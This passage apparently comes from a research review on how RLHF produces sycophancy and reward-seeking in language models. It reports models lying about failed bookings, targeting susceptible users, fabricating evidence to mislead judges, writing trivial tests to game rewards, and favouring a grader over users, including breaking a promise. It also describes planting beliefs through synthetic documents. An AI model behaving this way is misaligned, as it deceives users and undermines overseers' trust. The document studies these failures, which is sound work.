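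In the version with swapped letters, copying the activity at the last token had almost no effect before layer 17 of 32. In the version with an opinion, copying began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and influences which answer it retrieves.

A few attention heads in the earlier layers carry most of this signal. Replacing the output of four of them with their output on the plain prompt cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. In a separate test, switching off one of these opinion heads raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, and lowered it by no more than 6 points on plain questions. In the other two models, from Mistral and Google, the signal was spread over more heads.

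The heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed in the top ten when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described an answer without naming it, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later layers look up. When Chen and colleagues moved these heads' output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of the answer-retrieval heads did.

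If the user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they haven't named a preferred answer. In this case, only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user did name one. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Sycophancy therefore has at least two mechanisms, which is some evidence against the idea that a single aim of pleasing people directly drives all of it.

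These experiments found no representation of a rater in either mechanism, but they could have missed one. Copying activity between two prompts reveals only what differs between them. If the model had a constant representation of raters as enjoying agreement, it would be present with and without the user's opinion, so the comparison would not detect it.

### The same heads before tuning

Chen and colleagues also looked for the heads in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to, so they replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement, "The answer is (B)," and used the same wording for the tuned model. Copying one head's output reverses some of the shift between the two answers. The effects below are the share reversed, averaged over the ten strongest heads in the tuned model.

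| Heads | Base model | Tuned model | Shared among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 0.117 | 0.118 | 9 |

Tuning left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. Opinion heads would help even a base model predict text, because if a text states that the answer is B and then begins to give the answer, B is a sensible prediction. Tuning appears to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built for continuing text consistently.

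The doubling comes from heads picked for being strongest in the tuned model, which exaggerates the contrast with the base model. Comparing all the early heads avoids this problem. The tuned effects rise by 1.33 for each unit of base effect, with a correlation of 0.68. Dividing 1.33 by 0.68 shows that the effects are about twice as spread out in the tuned model, which supports real amplification. However, the measure gives each head's share of the shift, not the size of the shift, so it does not mean that tuning made the model twice as sycophantic. The tuned model also read its prompts in a chat format that the base model lacks, and, as in the other comparisons of base and tuned models, ratings may account for only part of the change.

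### Wrong answers that judges accept

A model can agree with a stated opinion easily because the opinion is in the prompt, but convincing someone of a wrong answer seems to require more, such as knowing what that person will fail to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

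On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The reading model trained against a reward model based on either human judgements of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbots. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. These tests imitated the simple checks people had written in a pilot study.

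| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was unearned. The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so they had not become lazier.

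The researchers then repeated the training with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before. So reinforcement learning alone does not produce convincing errors, and the flawed reward is probably the cause. The control is less conclusive on the reading task, because its reward depended only on the chosen answer, not the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure. Rewarding sound arguments might also have made the model more persuasive.

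The control run is not evidence about intent, because a different reward should lead to a different policy on any account of RLHF. If consistent arguments with plausible quotations score well, training will make them more common, and they will support wrong answers as effectively as right ones. Both models invented evidence, but after RLHF the inventions were more believable and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. A habit of writing well-supported prose would be enough to produce this. Indifference to truth doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone either, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking produces such indifference, which shows up as empty rhetoric and unverified claims as well as flattery.

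Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that detects bad behaviour almost perfectly in a model trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On their own model, the probe did little better than chance. This fits the idea that the model does not represent its errors as deception, but the probe may have been measuring the wrong thing.

The programs are harder to explain as a matter of style. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all the tests that the judges wrote, which were not used in training. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the earlier model's program passed 58% but was easier to read and to find errors in. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people will test. A simpler explanation is that the judges' tests and the reward both relied on easy cases, so a program that handled those cases did well on both.

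### Problems with the reading experiment

Faults in the training may explain much of the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

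In a rerun of the original set-up with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. If it were choosing answers by how easy they would be to defend to a judge, its choice would presumably vary with the question. It seems instead to have defaulted to one letter and then argued for it.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They tested only this set-up, one of three, and did not repeat the human study. An online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend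 shortening the passage as realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long article either.

The reply has some merit, since real raters do approve of things they cannot check. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice, and developers would normally make sure that a model can see the text it has to answer questions about. The human judgements still show that a model can learn to convince people when it cannot find the correct answer, but they are weak evidence that it will do so when it can find that answer and would earn more reward for giving it. The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

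### An update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and they note that it has happened in a commercial product. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that day it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

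The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

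OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on user approval, which had also helped to train the model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction when it decided to release the model.

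This account fits amplification well, because OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards and a tendency it had already discussed internally became much stronger. But OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the thumbs-up signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode shows that rewarding approval can increase flattery in a deployed product, but it gives no evidence about whether GPT-4o represented its users as people who would rate it.

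### Singling out susceptible users

When a thumbs-up comes from the person in the conversation, the user is also the rater, so the model can learn about its rater from what the user writes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users and rating the replies. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid imitating the worst-rated sixteenth.

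The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds it learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error, and to encourage people who wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs. When the researchers used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

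In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users gave high ratings when the model encouraged their bad habits, and notes about them mentioned traits such as being easily convinced. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and to treat the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference from the original model.

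An invented example shows how selective behaviour can raise ratings. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, always giving sound advice averages 7.92 and always encouraging averages 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users averages 8.02. The gain is tiny, but the training method could have made the selective strategy easier to find. Conversations with susceptible users are only 2% of the total but could make up as much as a third of the best-rated sixteenth, so they could strongly influence what the model imitates.

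Such selectivity suggests a model of the rater, because the language model appears to identify vulnerable users and adjust its behaviour to exploit them. Williams and colleagues reran the experiment with different cues and half of the users susceptible, and the results weaken this interpretation.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned faster than when the notes called susceptible users gullible. Nothing in ordinary text suggests that people who like red want encouragement to gamble, so the association must have come from training rather than general knowledge of people. A habit of responding to the word "red" would be enough to explain the behaviour. The faster learning is weaker evidence, because Williams and colleagues suspect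 that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it tried harmful replies less often.

Another version gave both kinds of user identical opening messages and no notes, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Using a person's reactions as the cue is closer to forming a picture of the rater. But the model still often failed to tell the users apart, and it may have learned only that some kinds of reply tend to come before a good rating.

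Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. It rarely stated a harmful motive openly. If the reasoning is accurate, the model represents the user in some detail but does not take the rating into account. But the reasoning may be inaccurate. The researchers found that the model would misread the user's situation to justify what training had rewarded, which suggests that it produced reasons to fit a habit it had already learned.

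The model has fewer opportunities for such targeting with paid raters. It normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When raters hold the conversations themselves, however, their messages reveal something about them.

### What amplification leaves unexplained

Agreement with a stated opinion has the simplest explanation. Base models already contain most of the attention heads that carry the opinion, tuning strengthens them, and picking high-scoring answers can increase agreement without further training. A model of the rater would add nothing to this explanation. The evidence is less complete when the user only expresses doubt, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the heads that suppress the original answer exist in the base model.

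Amplification of tendencies from pretraining explains the simulated therapist less well. Safety training had nearly removed the tendency to encourage a gambler. Repeated rounds of selection can make a rare response common, as the formula allows, but the dependence on favourite colour was new, and text prediction alone would not have produced it. The learned-habits account explains this dependence easily, since training can attach an old behaviour to a new cue.

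Some of the behaviour carried over to other tasks, which is the observation that a narrow habit explains worst. A model that Williams and colleagues had trained to give harmful personal advice also lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained to do. A habit of encouraging smokers should not lead a model to report a flight that it never booked. The model may have learned something more general, such as telling people whatever they will be glad to hear. Or it may just have lost some of its safety training, which had discouraged both behaviours. The first possibility involves predicting how a person will react, and in these simulations that person is also the rater.

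In all of these experiments, the answer the user wanted to hear was nearly always the one that earned a good rating, so the results give little evidence about whether the model has a habit of agreeing or aims to satisfy the rater.

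## Ratings of single replies and of whole conversations

Raters can reward flattery within a single reply. Other behaviour brings a benefit only later in a conversation, so a model can learn it from ratings only if the ratings cover the later turns or the raters foresee them. The amount of text each rating covers therefore limits the kind of planning that training can reward.

### One reply as one choice

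Standard RLHF ends the episode after one scored reply, so researchers call it a contextual bandit. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, makes one choice and gets a reward, and the choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines this setting as a conversation with a horizon of one turn. Because the choice is a whole reply, training still credits early tokens for what follows in the same reply, which the token-level lookahead value measures. Training doesn't credit them for what the user writes next or for how well the model then responds.

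Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The model can guess what the user means and answer, or it can ask.

| Reply | Rating now | Rating on the next turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Training on single replies favours answering directly, while training on the total rating favours asking the question. If a discount factor γ multiplies the later rating, asking has the higher total only when 0.4 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which requires γ above two thirds. Standard RLHF in effect sets γ to zero. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a reference model that answers and asks equally often, the best policy for single replies asks 12% of the time. The best policy for the total asks 73% of the time, if the later replies stay the same.

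The training data may also include the second turn, in which the model's reply to the clarified request scores 0.9. Training then makes that reply more likely, but the score does not count toward the question that made the reply possible. A model could therefore become good at using clarifications without learning to ask for them.

Planning across turns is also harder than planning within a reply, because the user writes part of the text. A question's value is an average over the answers the user might give. A score for the whole conversation therefore rewards a model for predicting users and for influencing them. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with a price that seems far too high. A judge scoring each turn separately would mark this down, although it may be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

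### Scoring the whole conversation

To compare the two kinds of training, Shani and colleagues trained small language models as teachers. Each teacher had to explain a topic to a student, played by another model, without knowing in advance how that student liked to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of human raters. For single-turn training, it compared two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and was instructed to consider their effect on the overall conversation. For multi-turn training, it compared two finished conversations.

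With 3-billion-parameter teachers, Gemini Ultra rated the conversations of the teacher trained with multi-turn RLHF above those of the teacher trained on single replies 82% of the time, but with 770-million-parameter teachers it did so only 55% of the time. Another method, multi-turn preference optimisation, uses no reward model and improves the policy by comparing its conversations with one another. Its best version beat single-reply training more than 90% of the time with the larger teachers and 72% with the smaller ones.

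Shani and colleagues also tried basing the single-reply labels on what happened later, by continuing the conversation from each of the two replies and having the judge compare the endings. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against this method, according to a smaller AI judge. They suggest this is partly because the labels reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation, so they become less accurate as training changes the policy.

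These win rates show that conversation-level training produced lessons the judge preferred, but they don't show what the better teachers did differently. Experiments on clarifying questions give more evidence about that.

### Asking instead of guessing

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scored each reply by having a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. The score depended on whether the task succeeded, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging an AI judge found the conversation. On a document-writing task, training on these scores produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction than training on immediate rewards, even when the immediate rewards measured the same qualities.

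In one case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code but wrongly assumes that the user also wants common words removed. The other asks the user about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, and a measure of task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher when the scoring covered the next two or three turns.

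The model also asked more questions on a test unlike the coding tasks it was trained on. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the model Wu and colleagues started from. But it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. Training had therefore taught it partly to recognise ambiguity and partly just to ask more often. In a study with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time, though some complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

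Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, isolated the effect of the labels more cleanly by ranking the same candidate questions in different ways. They started with models that always asked a question. One ranking came from a reward model trained on millions of preferences between single replies. Another depended on whether the model found the answer each simulated user wanted after that user replied. With Llama 3, training on the single-reply ranking left the score for correct answers almost unchanged (31.5 before, 30.9 after), while training on the outcome ranking raised it to 36.5. In a separate test, a Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer asked 12% of the time before training on outcomes and 56% after.

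Training that takes later turns into account can therefore change how models steer conversations, at least by making them ask more and better questions. The evidence comes mostly from simulated users, and none of these experiments tested whether a model represents the user's next message when it decides to ask. A learned habit of asking whenever a request leaves something open could produce the same results.

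Like Q♯, the earlier method in *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a separate network for planning. It froze Llama-2-7B-chat and trained a small planner that took the model's internal summary of the conversation as input before each turn. The planner's output became two artificial tokens at the start of the model's input, which changed what the model wrote. In simulated negotiations and other social situations lasting three rounds, the model's average score rose from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 scored 3.53, too close to 3.59 to tell which model did better, given the uncertainty. In one case, the planner turned a curt proposal to split some property equally into a more open negotiation, and both sides did better.

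### Which turn deserves the credit

A single score for a long conversation gives the same credit to a good question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake, as Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. They add a signal from the user's next message, which is noisy but gives some information about what the model has just done. The gains were mainly on telecom tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the telecom gains disappeared when the researchers randomised whether each reaction counted as good or bad.

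Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, instead divide the final score among the turns. A second language model learns to predict the outcome, and its implicit reward, calculated as in DPO and summed over turn k, gives that turn a score R_k. The turn then receives the share

exp(R_k/η) / Σ_j exp(R_j/η)

of the conversation's reward, where η controls how evenly the method spreads it. With η = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 1, the turns would receive 58%, 21% and 21%. In a maths tutoring conversation, the turn that cleared up an ambiguity at the start received the most credit from the twentieth training step onwards. That is the credit that single-reply training withholds from a clarifying question.

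Some methods base the reward on the user's future state. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes an emotional-support model whose replies are rewarded by how much a simulated user's state of mind improves over the next few turns. This trains the model to influence the user, and the result depends heavily on how realistic the simulation is.

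Scoring a model over many steps does not necessarily make every one of its choices more far-sighted. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with automatic graders on tasks that take many steps. One task was FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The game is small enough for the exact long-run value of every move to be calculated, assuming perfect play afterwards. For a coding task, they scored each attempt by the tests it passed. They put a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after training.

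| Situations in which the trained model chose better | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Just after an error that the researchers had inserted | 65.7% | 67.3% |

On average, the model's individual steps were no better after training, and its early steps were slightly worse. It did better at recovering from errors and in later steps, but this advantage shrank or even reversed when the researchers allowed fewer turns. If the training had mainly taught the model to look ahead, its early moves on FrozenLake should have improved, because the value of a move includes its later consequences. The model seems to have learned to keep trying and correct its mistakes instead. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move with its exact long-run value, performance under tight turn limits held up much better. Scoring single steps can therefore teach far-sighted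 behaviour if whoever gives the scores can foresee the later results.

### Foresight from the rater

Human raters may already supply some of this foresight. The usual model of preferences assumes that people compare the rewards collected within the two pieces of behaviour they see. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) gives a counterexample from a grid game in which every step deducts one point. Two paths of equal length get the same score, yet people strongly prefer the one that takes the best route to the goal.

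Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, that is, how far a choice falls short of the best one available. The advantage of an action a in situation s is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* is the total reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and V* is the total reward from behaving optimally throughout. Summing the advantages over a piece of behaviour and changing the sign gives its regret. In the example, V* is 1.3. The clarifying question has an advantage of 0 and the direct answer one of −0.1. Putting these into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 52% chance that a rater prefers the question, whereas the immediate ratings of 0.4 and 0.6 give 45%.

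If raters score each reply by how well they expect the conversation to go after it, the reward model learns advantages, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring reply on each turn also does best over the whole conversation. The training algorithm is the same, and only the interpretation of the score changes. A policy could learn from these single-reply ratings to ask well-timed questions without predicting what a user will say, because the raters' scores already reflect their predictions.

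Knox reports that the regret model better describes the preferences his group collected, but he offers it only as a hypothesis about people who rate chatbots. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that these raters often put a complete answer based on a guess above a useful question. Raters may well look ahead and still undervalue questions, because they cannot see the reply a question would lead to.

Raters also have to guess how capable the language model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces optimal behaviour in the regret model with whatever the rater expects the language model to do. If a rater expects the follow-up to a clarifying question to deserve 0.7 instead of 0.9, the question is worth 1.1 in total and the rater prefers the direct answer.

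To test whether such beliefs matter, they asked people to choose between videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster drive that left less room for error and one more cautious drive. Beforehand, some participants had watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. The study supports the idea that people consider what an agent might do next, but driving videos are very different from chatbot replies.

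Raters' foresight is also limited because the reply can change what they expect to happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on simulated customers' ratings. When customers rated the conversation before finding out what they had bought, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, the assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose. The false claim earned approval within one conversation by making the outcome look better than it would be, so the assistant did not need to plan for what would happen after the sale.

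### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn foresight from the rater into a safety method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with later rewards. MONA judges step i by

r_i + approval_i

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without observing what actually happens afterwards. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

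In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the program's score was the share of those tests it passed. Suppose the judge gives thorough and trivial tests the same score of 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so the test-writing step earns 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. MONA counts only the judge's score for that step, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making its later task easier.

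As expected, ordinary training taught the models to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA wrote better programs, although their measured reward was lower. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward could influence the first. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to show much effect.

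Standard RLHF resembles MONA if each reply counts as one step, because a rater scores the reply and nothing that happens later changes that score. RLHF therefore shares MONA's limits. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, which needs only one reply, and that a model trained with it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that the protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. In another task, a model had to summarise loan applications and then decide on the loans. It left nationality out of its summaries, even though including it would have helped the model score well. When the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision, the model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The methods of Wu and colleagues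 and Liang and colleagues also rely on simulated outcomes, and Farquhar and colleagues argue against such feedback for very capable future systems. A rater who has to forecast can be wrong or misled, but simulated outcomes reward any strategy that works in the simulation, including one that nobody would have approved.

### What would be surprising after single-reply training

A model trained only on single-reply ratings could well build an argument towards its conclusion or prepare a rhyme, since both happen within the reply. It could also ask clarifying questions, suggest a next step or teach a topic in a sensible order. Raters can recognise the value of these without seeing the rest of the conversation, and the base model learned from text in which people do all of them. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about myopic training in general. Such training removes an incentive for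 long-range strategies, but a model may still have them, just as training on one token at a time produces coherent paragraphs.

It would be more surprising if a model trained on ratings of single replies accepted a worse rating now for a better one later, in a way that no rater would have endorsed. For example, it might give a deliberately weak first answer so that its correction seems impressive, or spend several turns lowering a user's expectations before offering mediocre work. Single-reply training penalises the earlier replies and never credits them with the later gain. If a model did this consistently, something else would have to explain it, perhaps imitation of manipulative people in its pretraining data or a goal that extends beyond the reply.

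The same behaviour would be much less surprising in a model trained on scores for whole conversations or long tasks, as many agents now are. The simulated therapist that learned to exploit susceptible users, for instance, was trained on the best-rated conversations, so its training could reward an early remark for its effect on a later one. We therefore need to know how much of the interaction each training score covered before treating a long-range strategy as a sign of hidden aims.

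## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

To tell whether a model aims to satisfy its users or its grader, researchers need a model that believes its grader rewards one thing while its users or developers want another. A high score alone cannot distinguish the two aims. The studies of flattery could not distinguish them either, because the reply that users wanted to hear was nearly always the one that earned a good rating.

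Højmark and colleagues artificially gave models beliefs about what their grader rewards and measured whose wishes the models followed. This is the most direct test so far of reward-seeking, which means acting on such beliefs. But the graders were automated and the tasks mostly involved coding, so the results may not carry over to human approval.

### Why telling the model is not enough

The simplest approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved late in training) reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

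Prompts can therefore reveal reward-seeking, but they are a poor way to measure how strong it is. A capable model may notice that the prompt describes two parties with conflicting preferences, conclude that someone is testing it, and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. In one version, the user's message to GPT-5.5 included a statement that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 or 40 percentage points, depending on the other party. After the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", it slightly favoured the other party. The o3 checkpoints often ignored the stated preferences unless the researchers also instructed them to think about those preferences. OpenAI reports that by the end of such training the model's reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether it thought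 it was in training.

Højmark and colleagues also distrust the prompt version because it showed no consistent rise in reward-seeking between an early and a late o3 checkpoint. This is a weaker reason, since the measurement was meant to test whether there was a rise. They have some independent reason for doubt, because the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink the effect of anything stated in a prompt.

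### Planting beliefs with invented documents

Instead, they used synthetic document finetuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. The model learns to predict the text of these documents, much as it did in pretraining. The later test prompts do not mention the claim, so they contain no obvious conflict for the model to detect.

The researchers described a world in which the claim holds. A language model then extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 blog posts, memos, news articles and other documents, totaling roughly 10 million tokens. In one of these worlds, OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to explicit loops. Other worlds concerned the choice between single and double quotation marks, and whether a program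 should handle errors or stop at them. These are matters of taste, so little besides the grader's preference should push a model to change its style.

The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how models behave, because a model might copy behaviour it had read about. Anthropic has used documents that do describe behaviour, portraying its model Claude as driven to maximise reward, and any change after training on them could be imitation.

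An early version of the experiment planted a belief about only one party, and it failed. When the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, the models' style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leaders would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would ruin a test of reward-seeking, because a model that wants to please users could learn that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

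They therefore teach each copy of the model that the grader and users have opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another learns the reverse. Each copy reads as many documents about the grader as about users, with nearly equal numbers of tokens. Both copies then solve the same programming problems. Other pairs of copies replace users with OpenAI's leadership or EU law, which serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to think about it.

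### The gap between the copies

Let f be a style, such as comprehensions, and ¬f its opposite. G is the grader, D is the other party, and R is the share of programs that use f. The measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

The invented figures below show what three kinds of model might do if the other party is the user.

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Gap |
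|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Follows users | 30% | 90% | −60 points |
| Follows the grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |

Percentage points are misleading near 0% and 100%. If a model already uses comprehensions 95% of the time, a new belief can add at most 5 points, however strongly the model responds to it. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, so they add one program with the style and one without it to the counts before calculating each rate.

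### Checking the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap reveals whom a model tries to please, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders in tasks where the three disagreed. They kept the attempts in which it followed the instruction, rewrote its reasoning to remove any sign of the instruction, and trained a separate copy of the model on the edited attempts for each party.

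On short Python problems, each organism favoured the party it had learned to please. The grader organism used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when users did. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user organism leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets of tasks, but not always far enough to favour them.

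That explanation is plausible, which makes a single gap hard to interpret. Documents about one party may also be more believable or memorable than documents about another. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because such differences between the documents would affect both versions.

### The grader's influence grew during training

The o3 checkpoints allow this kind of comparison. They come from four points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

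Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the first and last checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. In each case, the estimated probability of a rise rounds to 1.000. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every party in its documents.

The rise was clearest on the short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, and less consistent elsewhere. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17%. All four checkpoints come from a single training run, so other runs could turn out differently.

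### Breaking a promise when the grader rewards it

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty, and another set reversed the two. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a particular file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without it. The figures show how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

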